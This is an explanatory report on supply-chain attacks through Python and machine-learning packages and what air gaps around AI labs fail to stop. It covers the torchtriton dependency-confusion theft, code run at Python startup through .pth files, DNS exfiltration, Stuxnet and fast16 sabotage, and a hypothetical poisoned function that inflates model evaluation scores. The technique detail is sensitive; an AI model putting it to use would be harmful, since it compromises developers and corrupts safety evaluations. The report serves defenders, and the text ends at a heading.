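# Supply-chain compromises of Python and machine-learning software, and what air gaps do not stop

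## How Python and machine-learning software reaches an isolated network

In a software supply-chain compromise, an attacker puts harmful code into something other people already depend on, such as a published library or the system that builds it. The victims then install the harmful code themselves through routine updates. AI developers are attractive targets because they write most of their software in Python, on top of open-source code that strangers maintain, and run it on machines that hold some of the most valuable files in the industry.

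An air gap defends a network by separating it from all outside networks, so that data crosses only by a deliberate, controlled transfer. The people who work on such an isolated network still need Python and the other software their models run on, so somebody has to bring the files in. If an attacker has already tampered with those files, the attacker's code comes in with them.

### From a repository to a package index

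A package is a unit of software published under a name and version for others to install. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and maintains many of the libraries used with them, publishes a package called tokenizers, which splits text into the pieces a language model reads. Its source code is in a public GitHub repository, where the maintainers (the people authorized to change it) review and accept edits. The computationally intensive parts are written in Rust, a compiled language, with a thin layer of Python on top.

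When the maintainers mark a version as ready, an automated system called a build pipeline fetches the source code, compiles it for Linux, macOS and Windows, and uploads the results to a package index. A package index is a server from which people install packages by name, and the main public one for Python is PyPI.

The upload contains two kinds of file. A source distribution, Python's usual form of release archive, holds the source code that maintainers publish for a version, with instructions for building it. Its contents can differ from the public repository. A wheel is a zip file of the ready-built package, which the installer copies into place. A package with compiled parts needs many wheels per version, because each works only on certain operating systems and processors, and often with only one version of Python. The installer, usually pip or the newer alternative uv, picks the wheel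 that fits the machine and uses the source distribution if there is none.

An engineer who reads the tokenizers repository on GitHub can't be sure what is in the wheel that pip will install, because nothing in the wheel format itself proves which source code a wheel came from.

### Dependencies and version resolution

Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, to work. A dependency is transitive if a package needs it only because another of its dependencies does. Each package lists its dependencies and the versions it accepts. During version resolution, the installer searches for one set of versions that satisfies all those lists, normally preferring the newest release allowed.

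PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, shows how quickly the set grows. On an ordinary Linux machine with Python 3.12, a request for version 2.6.0, from January 2025, installs PyTorch and 23 other packages. Thirteen of the 23 are Nvidia's libraries for computing on its graphics chips. Two are transitive dependencies. PyTorch needs sympy, a package for symbolic mathematics, which needs mpmath. It also needs Jinja2, a package for filling in text templates, which needs MarkupSafe. Few people who install PyTorch have considered who maintains MarkupSafe. Tokenizers and tools for loading data and tracking experiments add more packages.

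The same release also shows why resolution matters for security. It requires exactly version 1.13.1 of sympy but accepts any version of Jinja2, so two people who run the same command a week apart may get different code even though PyTorch has not changed. The usual remedy is pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version, ideally together with the cryptographic hash of its file. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file does. A lock file records the pinned versions and any hashes for all dependencies, including transitive ones, so it is a natural list of what to bring into an isolated network. Checking the hashes ensures that later downloads match the pinned files, but it does not detect a file that was already compromised when it was pinned.

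### Across the gap to a training machine

The transfer usually starts on a staging machine, which is connected to the internet but not to the isolated network. An operator there works out which package versions are needed, downloads the files and screens them. The files then cross on physical media or over a one-way link. Inside the isolated network, another operator loads them into a mirror, a copy of some or all of a package index. Installers on the training machines are configured to use the mirror instead of PyPI, so `pip install tokenizers` works much as it would anywhere else.

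Some organisations mirror a large part of PyPI so that researchers never have to wait for a package, while others admit only the packages on an approved list. A large mirror brings in thousands of packages that nobody in the organisation has looked at.

### When a package can run code

A package in a mirror can do harm only once a machine runs some part of it, which can happen at three moments.

A package's code can first run during the build. To install from a source distribution, the installer runs the package's own build code with the permissions of the user who started the installation. Installing a wheel skips this step. Downloading a source distribution can also trigger it, because `pip download` may run the build code to find out what the package depends on. A malicious package can therefore compromise the staging machine before inspection begins, even if the operator only downloads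 it. Pip has an option that refuses all source distributions, but the command then fails if a package has no suitable wheel.

When a program imports a package, Python runs the package's top-level code before the program calls any of the package's functions, and compiled parts can also run code as they load. Importing one package normally imports several of its dependencies, so the payload, the part of a malicious package that does the harm, can be in a transitive dependency that the program's author has never heard of.

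The least familiar moment at which a package can run code is when Python itself starts. According to the Python documentation's *site* page, Python loads a module called site whenever it starts, and this module searches the folder of installed packages for files whose names end in `.pth`. These files are meant to add folders to the list of places where Python looks for code. For compatibility with old packages, Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`, whether or not anyone uses the package that put the file there. Debian's *site.rst*, a copy of the documentation from before the latest changes, explains that code is limited to single lines to discourage anything complex. This limit does little to hinder an attacker, since one line can import a module of any size.

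Installing a wheel runs none of its code, but a wheel can carry a `.pth` file, which can run code the next time Python starts. That may well be when the security scanner starts, if the scanner is a Python program in the same environment. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* gives version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM, a backdoored release from October 2026, as its example of code that runs on every Python start. Programs use LiteLLM to call many companies' language models.

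Python's developers are changing the mechanism but not removing it. Python 3.15 introduces `.start` files, which name a function for Python to call at startup, and deprecates the `import` lines in `.pth` files. Python 3.18 will ignore those lines. Where a `.start` file and a `.pth` file share a name, Python 3.15 uses the `.start` file and skips the `import` lines in the `.pth` file, while older versions read only the `.pth` file. One package can therefore run different code at startup on Python 3.14 and on 3.15, and a test on one version does not cover the other. An inspector has to look for both kinds of file and for modules called `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`, which Python also tries to import at startup. Starting Python with the `-S` option turns all of this off, but it also removes the folder of installed packages from Python's search path, so it is of little use for a training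 job.

### Why compiled wheels are hard to read

A reviewer can read the Python files in a wheel, which are plain text, but the compiled parts are machine code. A compiler discards the comments and most of the names that made the source readable, then rearranges the rest to run faster. Specialists can work out what machine code does, but slowly, and the PyTorch 2.6.0 wheel for Linux is more than 700 megabytes.

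Comparing a wheel with its source code is hard because two compilers, or two versions of one compiler, turn the same source into different bytes. A mismatch proves nothing unless the reviewer can repeat the original build exactly. Build tools also commonly copy other projects' compiled libraries into a wheel so that it will work on any machine, and those copies are not in any dependency list. Most of the thirteen Nvidia libraries have no public source code to compare with.

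### Air gaps and RAND's security levels

The case for isolating AI systems rests mainly on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without restrictions and without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. It drew on interviews with 32 experts in security and AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the techniques and know-how behind the models. Only the upper three levels bear on imported software.

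| Level | Attackers it should stop | Imported software, for weights (2024) | Imported software, for know-how (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An inventory of all software; minimal outside code with access to the weights | Individual review of dependencies; pinned versions |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A strict list of permitted applications; SLSA Level 3 for all software | SBOMs; reproducible builds for key software |
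| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software only from inside the organisation or "an extremely reliable source" | Two-person physical transfers, with checks before and after |

SLSA is a scale for how well a build pipeline resists tampering and documents what it made. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of components, and a reproducible build produces a bit-for-bit identical file every time. RAND puts complete network isolation at level 5, for weights outside production use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce an air gap one level earlier, for production systems that handle highly sensitive know-how.

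Taken literally, RAND's wording for level 5 would require a laboratory to write each of the 24 packages in a PyTorch installation itself, including MarkupSafe, or vouch for its source as extremely reliable. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach level 5. The newer measures are closer to what an engineering team could do now, but the evidence behind them is thin on supply-chain attacks, because only one of the 20 experts at the study's workshop had expertise in that subject.

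The most detailed current work on the highest security level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from March, describes an air-gapped network with smaller "weight enclaves" inside it. All external data must stay in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until it has passed automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. Only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside an enclave. But code without full human review may run in confined machines in the wider network, largely so that AI models can carry out experiments.

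These rules do not fit open-source packages well. Malicious code counts as dangerous external data, so a package would go through staging and screening, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Their supply-chain controls deal mostly with hardware and suppliers, and several rely on contracts that pass security duties from a contractor to its subcontractors, but a volunteer who maintains a small Python package has signed no contract. In a keynote at the NDSS security symposium, Enck (2026) pointed to an essay by Thomas Depierre that makes the same complaint in its title, "I am not a supplier". The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so later versions may address this gap. For now, a laboratory that follows the draft would know to screen a wheel but would have little guidance on how to do it.

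### Where bad code can enter

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain and digital access to air-gapped networks as separate routes of attack. A poisoned package can serve as both. An attacker can add the payload at four places on the package's way from the repository to the training machine.

Attackers can exploit the way installers look up packages by name. An installer requests a name, and the index returns whatever someone has published under it. Attackers register names that closely resemble real ones, such as Enck's example of `req7est` for `request`. AI coding agents add a newer risk. Real Python warns that they sometimes install packages whose names they have made up, and attackers can register those names too. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package on a public index under a name that the victim uses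 on another index.

An attacker who steals a publishing account or gains control of the build pipeline can publish a malicious release under the package's real name, with a plausible version number. The public repository stays clean, so checking the source code on GitHub does not reveal the attack.

Maintainers are a third way in. A maintainer may turn malicious, or may tire of a project and hand it to a seemingly helpful newcomer who intends to add harmful code. The code then passes through the project's normal repository and pipeline, so every check on the release's origin succeeds. It can be detected only by reading it or watching what it does.

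The tools that build and scan packages are easy to overlook as a route for attack because they look like part of the defence. Before pip builds a source distribution, it fetches the build tools that the package's author listed, which a lock file written for the finished software usually omits. A scanner on the staging machine handles every file that will cross the gap, so an attacker who controls it can approve a malicious package or alter a good one. Operators also tend to update scanners sooner than anything else they run, to catch the latest threats.

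## What an air gap blocks and what it lets in

An air gap blocks network connections, but a poisoned package can still get in because the operators carry it across themselves. Once the package's code runs, the gap protects secrets well because stolen data has no easy way out, but it does very little to stop the code from tampering with work done inside the network.

### The seven stages of an attack

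An attack through imported software has up to seven stages, and isolation cuts three of them.

| Stage | What happens | Behind an air gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Malicious code reaches a machine in the network | Possible: operators bring it in |
| Execution | A machine runs the code | Possible: during a build, on import or when Python starts |
| Fetching further code | The code downloads the rest of the malware | Cut |
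| Remote command | The attacker sends instructions and sees the results | Cut |
| Collection | The code gathers passwords, keys or documents | Possible |
| Sending data out | The code passes what it gathered to the attacker | Cut |
| Local effect | The code changes, deletes or falsifies something inside the network | Possible |

Few attacks need all seven. A spy has to send data out, but a saboteur needs only entry, execution and a local effect, and isolation prevents none of those.

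Malicious packages often contain only a loader, a few lines of code that download the real payload. This keeps the visible part small and lets the attacker change the payload later. An air gap blocks the download, but the attacker can instead put the whole payload in the package. This gives a reviewer more to find, though the payload may still be hard to spot in a compiled wheel of several hundred megabytes.

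Losing remote command is a bigger handicap, because the attacker can't look around, find the interesting machines or fix mistakes. The attacker has to make every decision before publishing the package, and the code has to identify its target automatically.

An air gap does not completely cut off malicious code from the attacker, because operators still move files in and out. If the attacker still controls a package, its next update can bring new code into the network. Updates only carry data in, but most isolated networks also export files such as results, logs or finished models, and malicious code could try to hide data in them.

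### One package with two payloads

In a hypothetical case, researchers use an unremarkable, reliable package to average test scores. An attacker steals the maintainer's publishing account and releases a version containing a credential stealer and an altered averaging function.

The credential stealer searches the user's files for passwords and access keys, then sends them to a server. On a laptop with an internet connection, this takes a second or two. Inside an air-gapped network, the code finds the keys just as easily, but its request to the server fails, so the keys stay in the network. The code stops without an error message, and the user's program keeps running. If someone is monitoring the network's internal traffic, the failed request is also a good clue that the package is compromised, since a package that computes averages has no reason to make network requests.

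The altered function works correctly on fewer than 100 results, so the package passes its own tests and a quick trial on the staging machine. With 100 or more, it leaves out one failure in four. Suppose a laboratory tests a model 200 times and the model passes 180 times, a true rate of 90%. The function drops 5 of the 20 failures and reports 180 passes out of 195, or 92.3%. If the laboratory requires 92% for approval, it wrongly approves this model. The code makes no network requests, so there is no failed request to notice.

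Repeating the calculation on another machine gives 92.3% again, because that machine installed the package from the same mirror. To find the error, someone would have to count the failures with different software. (An attacker could also interfere with a model's training, which may be harder to notice than a wrong average.)

A weakness of the altered function is that its author had to guess that the victim would average more than 100 pass-or-fail results and that a gain of two percentage points would matter. On many networks it would run for years without changing any decision, and the attacker would never find out.

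### Malware that crossed on USB drives

Most of the public record of malware in isolated networks concerns USB drives. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 known malware frameworks, which are sets of components built to communicate across an air gap. All 17 used USB drives to cross it. All were built for espionage, and at least one was also built for sabotage. About half could only carry data out. Their components on the isolated side followed instructions that the attackers could not update, usually to find and copy certain files. Most of the others accepted just a few simple commands. Researchers have demonstrated covert physical ways to get data out of isolated computers, but ESET knew of no publicly confirmed attack that used one.

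All 17 frameworks attacked Windows, and more than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows autorun feature, which starts a program when someone plugs in a drive. None of them, as built, would have run on a Linux training machine, but a Python package can run on both systems.

In 2024, ESET described two more sets of tools from the espionage group GoldenJackal. The group used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the other against a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. How the group first got into either victim's internet-connected computers is unknown.

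At the embassy, the attack began on a PC with internet access. When someone plugged in a USB drive, malware copied itself onto the drive, probably disguised as a folder. Opening the "folder" on an isolated PC started a program that ESET calls GoldenDealer, which wrote a description of that PC to the drive. Back on the connected PC, GoldenDealer sent the description to the attackers' server, which returned programs to run. When someone next plugged the drive into the isolated PC, GoldenDealer was already running there, so it could run the new programs without anyone clicking on them.

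GoldenJackal had thus restored the attack stages that isolation cuts off, although data moved only as fast as an employee carried the drive between two computers. Any drive that travels in both directions across an air gap acts as a slow network connection.

Attackers are still developing such tools. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes Ruby Jumper, a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and linked to a group backed by North Korea. The attack starts with a malicious Windows shortcut file and ends with surveillance software on the victim's system.

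Organisations can block much of this by turning off autorun, allowing only approved drives and never taking a used drive back out. These rules do little against a poisoned package, because it arrives on an approved drive in an authorised transfer.

### Stuxnet and the engineers' own files

Stuxnet is the best-known malware to have reached an isolated network, and USB drives were only one of the ways it spread. It targeted the control equipment for uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which was not connected to the internet. The oldest known version was in circulation by November 2007, according to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues in *Stuxnet 0.5*. That version spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. An engineer who opened such a file during ordinary work infected the computer.

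This resembles a poisoned package much more than a booby-trapped USB drive does, because the engineers needed the files and brought them in on purpose. Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers went through contractors, whose laptops and drives were less well protected than the plant but had legitimate access to it. Versions from 2009 onwards could also spread by themselves, over local networks and on USB drives. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) used timestamps that the malware stored in each copy to trace about 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Symantec also thought a contractor or an insider might have carried the malware into the plant, but called its scenario speculation.

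Stuxnet could contact command servers, but it could carry out its sabotage without them. Symantec explains that the target computer probably had no internet access, so the attackers built every function needed for the sabotage into the program. Infected computers on the same local network could also pass newer versions to each other. When Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the command servers in August 2010, the attackers could no longer monitor the campaign, but the malware kept working. Langner found nothing in the code that would disable it on controllers it had already infected, so the attackers could not have called it off either.

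The early version sabotaged the centrifuges by closing valves to raise the gas pressure inside them. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop so that the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The later version changed the speed of the rotors about once a month, for less than an hour each time.

The extent of Stuxnet's damage is less certain than popular accounts suggest. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international inspectors' reports to show that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the highest number installed. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not confirm it, partly because these centrifuges often broke anyway.

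### Havex and trojanised updates

The attackers behind Havex, a remote-access tool for industrial espionage, broke into the websites of at least three suppliers of industrial software and equipment and replaced the installers there with versions that also installed Havex. *Havex Hunts For ICS/SCADA Systems* (Daavid, 2014), a post from the Finnish security company F-Secure, places the three in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium. Customers trusted the suppliers and got a working product, so nothing seemed wrong. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russian state hackers.

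A customer who took one of these installers into an isolated plant would have completed the entry and execution stages for the attackers. Havex could then have done very little, because it had to download further components from a command server. One of these components searched the local network for industrial control equipment and sent back what it found. CISA's advisory *ICS Focused Malware* (2014) reports that this component could not change any equipment, although in tests it crashed some of the software that communicates with the equipment. An air gap would have prevented even those crashes by blocking the component's download.

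Nobody knows whether this happened. F-Secure's analysts examined 88 variants of Havex and the 146 command servers they contacted, then traced about 1,500 internet addresses to look for victims. That method finds only infected computers that connect to a command server.

Attackers can turn an organisation's internal update server against it, as a 2026 campaign showed. Check Point Research's *Operation TrueChaos* (2026) describes attacks on governments in Southeast Asia through TrueConf, a videoconferencing program. The program did not check its updates properly, so an attacker who controlled an organisation's own TrueConf server could run any file on every computer connected to it. Help Net Security's *TrueConf zero-day vulnerability exploited to target government networks* notes that TrueConf is popular with governments and defence institutions because it can run on private networks without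 internet access. The attackers installed Havoc, a remote-control tool that is of little use without an internet connection, so at least some victims probably had one. But exploiting the weakness does not require internet access, and computers trust a package mirror in the same way they trusted the TrueConf server.

### fast16 and calculations that come out wrong

The closest real counterpart to the altered averaging function is fast16, sabotage malware whose main parts date from 2005. It was not publicly known until SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, described it in *fast16* (2026). The malware installs a driver that watches programs as Windows reads them from disk. When a program matches the driver's list of 101 code patterns, the driver alters the copy in memory so that certain calculations give wrong results.

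SentinelLABS identified only likely targets, including three engineering and simulation packages. Symantec's *Fast16* then confirmed one of the three, LS-DYNA, and added another program, AUTODYN. Both can simulate explosions. The malware tampers only with simulations of high explosives. In most variants, it starts only after the simulated material passes a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when an implosion compresses it. The malware then lowers the reported pressures gradually, so the curve has no sudden jump. Symantec concludes that the target was almost certainly nuclear weapons research.

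A scientist who doubted a result might have rerun the simulation on another computer. The fast16 malware seems designed to defeat that check, since it copies itself to other machines on the same network, which would then produce the same error. It does not spread outside that network. Someone who poisons a Python package would not need this copying mechanism, because the mirror supplies the same file to every machine.

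Neither company reports that the target network was isolated, so fast16 does not prove that anyone has done this across an air gap. It does show that a local effect of this kind needs no outside connection. But the attackers still needed information about the victims' software. The code contains separate rules for up to ten versions of the simulation programs, which suggests that the attackers followed the victims' updates for years. Anyone targeting a particular isolated network would need a similar source. Someone who poisons a popular open-source package needs less information, because the code and its usual applications are public.

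### How far the record supports isolation

Isolation has a good record against the attacks that Python users actually face. Most known package malware steals credentials, and it fails if it can't send them anywhere. An air gap stops the theft even if no scanner or reviewer caught the malware, which few other defences can do. The Havex case suggests that isolation also works against some state attackers. Attacks designed for isolated networks take many resources to develop. ESET notes that only advanced persistent threat groups, the skilled and patient teams that usually work for governments, have built frameworks for them, and considers it unusual that GoldenJackal built two in five years.

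But this record comes from attackers who aimed at connected machines. Someone who poisons a public package usually wants to steal as many passwords as possible before the index removes it. Nearly all the computers that will install the package are online, so the attacker has no reason to write a payload for the few that aren't. Adding one would not be hard, since the altered averaging function takes a few lines of Python and, unlike the credential stealer, needs no server. The expense that ESET describes comes largely from getting code into an isolated network and getting data back out. With a poisoned package, the network's operators bring the code in themselves, and a saboteur doesn't need to get data out.

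The record probably also misses attacks that stay inside an isolated network. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and ESET points out that isolated networks send none. Even malware that researchers have already collected can go unrecognised. Someone uploaded the main fast16 program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, nearly ten years before SentinelLABS explained it, and in 2026 only one of those products flagged it. None of the cases above involved an open-source package, but that is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because isolated networks don't send the reports that would help reveal one.

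Laboratories that isolate their networks do so mainly because of the state-backed groups in RAND's top two security levels, and we can learn least about those attackers from ordinary package malware. Langner judges that Stuxnet took a state's resources to develop, and SentinelLABS considers fast16 the work of a state too. Langner adds that imitators could manage with far fewer resources, and thinks the emphasis on air gaps after Stuxnet showed that people had not understood how the attack worked.

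## Choosing packages and the index they come from

The first step in bringing software into an isolated network is to decide exactly which file to fetch and from which server. A package name doesn't determine either, because anyone can register an unused name on PyPI, and two indexes can hold unrelated packages under the same name. In the last week of 2022, someone used this to get malware installed alongside test versions of PyTorch without touching PyTorch's code, accounts or servers.

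### The torchtriton compromise

PyTorch publishes automated daily builds, called nightlies, for people who want to try features before a stable release. In December 2022, the Linux nightlies depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's build of a language and compiler for graphics chips. PyTorch kept torchtriton on its own index and had never registered the name on PyPI.

Somebody else uploaded a fake package, which LinuxSecurity identifies as version 3.0.0. It contained a copy of the real code plus a compiled program called `triton`. From 25 to 30 December, pip installed it for Linux users who requested a nightly build of PyTorch. According to an advisory from PyTorch (2022), the program collected the computer's name, the username, the current folder, the DNS servers and all environment variables, which often hold access keys. It also read the system's lists of hosts and users, the user's Git configuration,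 the folder of SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It could upload only files smaller than 99,999 bytes.

The program sent the stolen data out through DNS, the system that translates server names into network addresses. Ducklin decompiled the program and explains the method in *PyTorch*, a post for the security company Sophos. The program compressed and encrypted the data, turned the result into letters and digits, and cut it into short pieces. It then looked up each piece as if it were the name of a server under the domain h4ck.cfd. A domain's owner can choose the server that answers such lookups, so the lookups themselves delivered the data. Ducklin points out that some networks filter web traffic strictly but let DNS through. The encryption key was inside the program, so anyone who had recorded the lookups could also read the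 stolen files.

According to PyTorch, the program ran only when something imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default. This offers limited reassurance because one of the main attractions of the nightlies was `torch.compile`, a new feature that uses Triton on graphics chips. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reports more than 2,300 downloads in a week. Mirrors and automated tests inflate such counts, so the number of people who lost data is unknown.

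The uploader claimed to be a researcher. The fake package's PyPI page said that it was not the real torchtriton, and Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* reports that the uploader claimed to have notified Facebook on 29 December. A notice on h4ck.cfd, reproduced in Security Affairs' *PyTorch compromised to demonstrate dependency confusion attack on Python environments*, mentioned only "metadata" such as the computer's name, not SSH keys. In an email quoted by Tech Monitor, the uploader admitted that sending so much data had been a mistake, saying that earlier tests had not collected enough to identify the victims. The uploader later claimed to have deleted everything, according to Wiz (2022). Victims had no way to check this, so they still had to replace their keys.

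PyTorch learned of the fake torchtriton package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. It withdrew every nightly build that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, registered a placeholder on PyPI and asked PyPI to hand over the old name. It is unclear when the danger ended. Ducklin says an empty package replaced the fake at 08:38 UTC that day, eight hours before PyTorch says it knew. California is eight hours behind GMT, so this may be a time-zone mistake. An operator whose mirror synchronised that day should look for the malicious program, whose hash PyTorch published, rather than rely on the reported times.

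### How pip chose the fake

Users installed PyTorch nightly builds with a command like `pip3 install --pre torch torchvision torchaudio --extra-index-url` followed by the address of PyTorch's index. The `--extra-index-url` option makes pip search that index as well as PyPI.

*PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change how installers treat multiple indexes, describes how pip chooses a file. Pip collects the matching files from all indexes into one list. It drops any file that fails a hash the user has supplied, then any that does not suit the machine. From the rest it picks the best match, normally the highest version, whichever index it came from. PyTorch's advisory is therefore wrong to say that the fake package was installed because PyPI "takes precedence". Pip's own documentation, quoted by Pipenv, calls the extra-index option unsafe for packages that are not in the main repository.

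Genuine torchtriton versions had numbers such as 2.0.0+d54c04abe2, as Anaconda's *torchtriton* shows. The part after the plus sign identifies the source code that PyTorch built. With an extra index, pip would choose as follows:

| Request | PyTorch's index offers | PyPI offers | Pip installs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any torchtriton | 2.0.0+d54c04abe2 | 3.0.0 | 3.0.0, the fake |
| Any torchtriton | 2.0.0+d54c04abe2 | 2.0.0 | The genuine package, since the suffix ranks it slightly higher |
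| Any torchtriton | 2.0.0+d54c04abe2 | 0.0.1, an empty placeholder | The genuine package |
| Exactly 2.0.0+d54c04abe2 | 2.0.0+d54c04abe2 | 3.0.0 | The genuine package |

The placeholder that PyTorch put on PyPI as a repair is harmless only because pip chooses the higher version number rather than giving PyPI precedence. The placeholder is version 0.0.1, as adamcysec notes in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, so pip installs the genuine pytorch-triton. If PyPI took precedence, pip would install the empty placeholder instead.

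The method used in the PyTorch attack was already known. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) describes how the security researcher Alex Birsan noticed that a file in one of PayPal's public projects listed packages that existed only inside PayPal, and wondered which copy an installer would choose if the same name also appeared on a public index. Birsan used the method to get into 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting the weakness, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021). Willison's *10th February 2021* (2021) singled out pip's extra-index option as the danger for Python users the day after Birsan's disclosure became news among developers, more than 22 months before the PyTorch attack.

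Pip's behaviour has not changed since. Its developers had been discussing the problem since 2018, and some regard the behaviour as intended. Stufft's proposal would have made pip stop with an error when two unconnected indexes offered the same package name. Python's developers accepted it provisionally, but rejected it in 2026 because it never met their conditions, which included working versions in both pip and PyPI.

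### Look-alike and invented names

Dependency confusion needs a second index, but a wrong package name can cause harm even when PyPI is the only index. The user may mistype the name, or a language model may make it up. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models from four companies about 40,000 programming questions each, half on Python and half on JavaScript, and checked the package names in the answers against the live indexes. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. For Python alone, the range was 4.4% to just under 6%. Commercial models averaged 5.2% in a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, so newer models have not solved the problem.

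All five models invented the same 88 PyPI names. Of these, 49 differ from a registered package by a single added, missing or changed character, so they double as look-alikes that a tired reviewer could easily approve. (Churilov measured the mistakes of models, not of people typing.)

Attackers have been slow to use such names. Of 2,282 invented names on both indexes, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of the 25 carried malware, while others may belong to researchers or defenders. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the indexes removed it. Churilov did not test coding agents that can search an index before they suggest a package. A search would catch unregistered names, but not names that an attacker has already registered.

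On an isolated network whose mirror holds only approved packages, an invented package name produces an error. The risk comes when a researcher then asks for the "missing" package and an operator fetches it from PyPI. The operator should take the name from the project's own website or repository, not from the request. With a full copy of PyPI, no operator checks the name before installation, and the mirror already contains any malicious look-alikes that were online when it was synchronised.

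### Controlling which index supplies a name

The simplest defence against dependency confusion is to use one index. Pip's `--index-url` option replaces PyPI instead of adding to it, and PyTorch's installation instructions in *Pytorch release 2.0* switched to it. This works only if the chosen index has a usable version of every dependency. PyTorch's index carries copies of numpy and other common packages, but arampatzis, in *uv*, describes a project that needed a newer numpy than it had.

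A single index address can also serve packages from several sources without showing it. Astral, the company behind uv, notes in its documentation, *Package indexes*, that some private indexes, including GitLab's, forward certain requests to PyPI. The forwarding server then has to choose between packages with the same name, so the risk of confusion moves to that server. SnoopJ (2023), in *Nightly PyTorch builds compromised*, recommends an index whose operator explicitly lists which packages are internal and takes the rest from PyPI.

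An isolated network can use its mirror as the only index, but the mirror's packages still come from outside indexes. If operators copy PyPI and PyTorch's index into one mirror without keeping them apart, pip finds both versions of torchtriton and picks the higher one.

By default, uv searches indexes in order, with PyPI last, and stops at the first one that has the name. In December 2022, searching this way would have found the genuine torchtriton on PyTorch's index and never reached the fake on PyPI. But according to Astral's documentation, uv always tries the next index when one reports that it doesn't have a package, and users can't turn this off. If someone deletes or renames an internal package, an attacker could therefore use its old name on PyPI. Users can also turn off the whole protection with the `unsafe-best-match` setting, which arampatzis gives as the solution to the numpy problem.

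A rule about where packages come from can look strict and still fail if it doesn't cover transitive dependencies. Astral gives an example configuration that takes torch from PyTorch's index and all other packages from PyPI. With that configuration in December 2022, uv would have fetched the genuine torch and then looked for its dependency torchtriton on PyPI, where only the fake was available.

Reserving names on PyPI protects even users who change nothing. Nvidia does this for its own libraries, according to a forum reply in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*. Reserved names also protect users who follow outdated instructions. In February 2023, a user quoted in *Triton installation and requires grad mismatch* was still following a PyTorch page that recommended installing torchtriton with an extra index. If the name had been free again,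 the same attack could have worked a second time. However, the owner has to remember every name and keep control of the account that holds them, and placeholders for internal packages publicly reveal what the organisation uses.

### What pinning protects and what it preserves

Pinning torchtriton to the hash of a genuine file would have stopped the attack even with the extra index, because pip discards files with the wrong hash before it compares versions. The hashes have to cover every transitive dependency. Pip enforces this by refusing to install any package without a hash once one package in the requirements file has one.

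Requiring an exact version gives less protection than also requiring a hash. Red Hat's *Torch downstream build does not depend on Triton* shows that PyTorch 2.7.1 requires exactly version 3.3.1 of triton, so an installer won't choose a higher version from another index. But different files can share the same version number. PyPI lets a package's owner add new wheels to an existing version, and another index may offer a different package with the same name and number.

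Pinning can also preserve a bad file. Suppose an engineer created a lock file on 27 December 2022, using pip's ordinary lookup with the extra index and accepting any version of torchtriton. Pip would have selected the fake, and the lock file would have recorded version 3.0.0 with the correct hash of the malicious package. Every later check would have passed, because the malicious file was the one the engineer had pinned.

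On a connected machine, this mistake becomes apparent fairly soon, because installation fails once PyPI has deleted the file. A mirror behind an air gap keeps its copy and would go on supplying the fake package to each new training machine. An administrator who wiped a suspicious machine and reinstalled it from the lock file would reinstall the malware too.

A reviewer can best catch a bad pin when the lock file changes. Lock files from uv record the index for each package, so a reviewer comparing the old and new files would have seen torchtriton move from PyTorch's index to PyPI and jump from 2.0.0 to 3.0.0. An unexpected change of index deserves an explanation before anyone approves the file, although neither change proves an attack. Plain requirements files usually don't record where each package came from, so a reviewer would have seen only the version jump. The fake package was online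 for only about five days, so waiting a week before accepting new releases would also have kept it out of new lock files.

A pinned package doesn't receive security fixes either, so somebody has to update the lock file regularly, and each update is another chance to pin a bad release.

### The same attack on an isolated network

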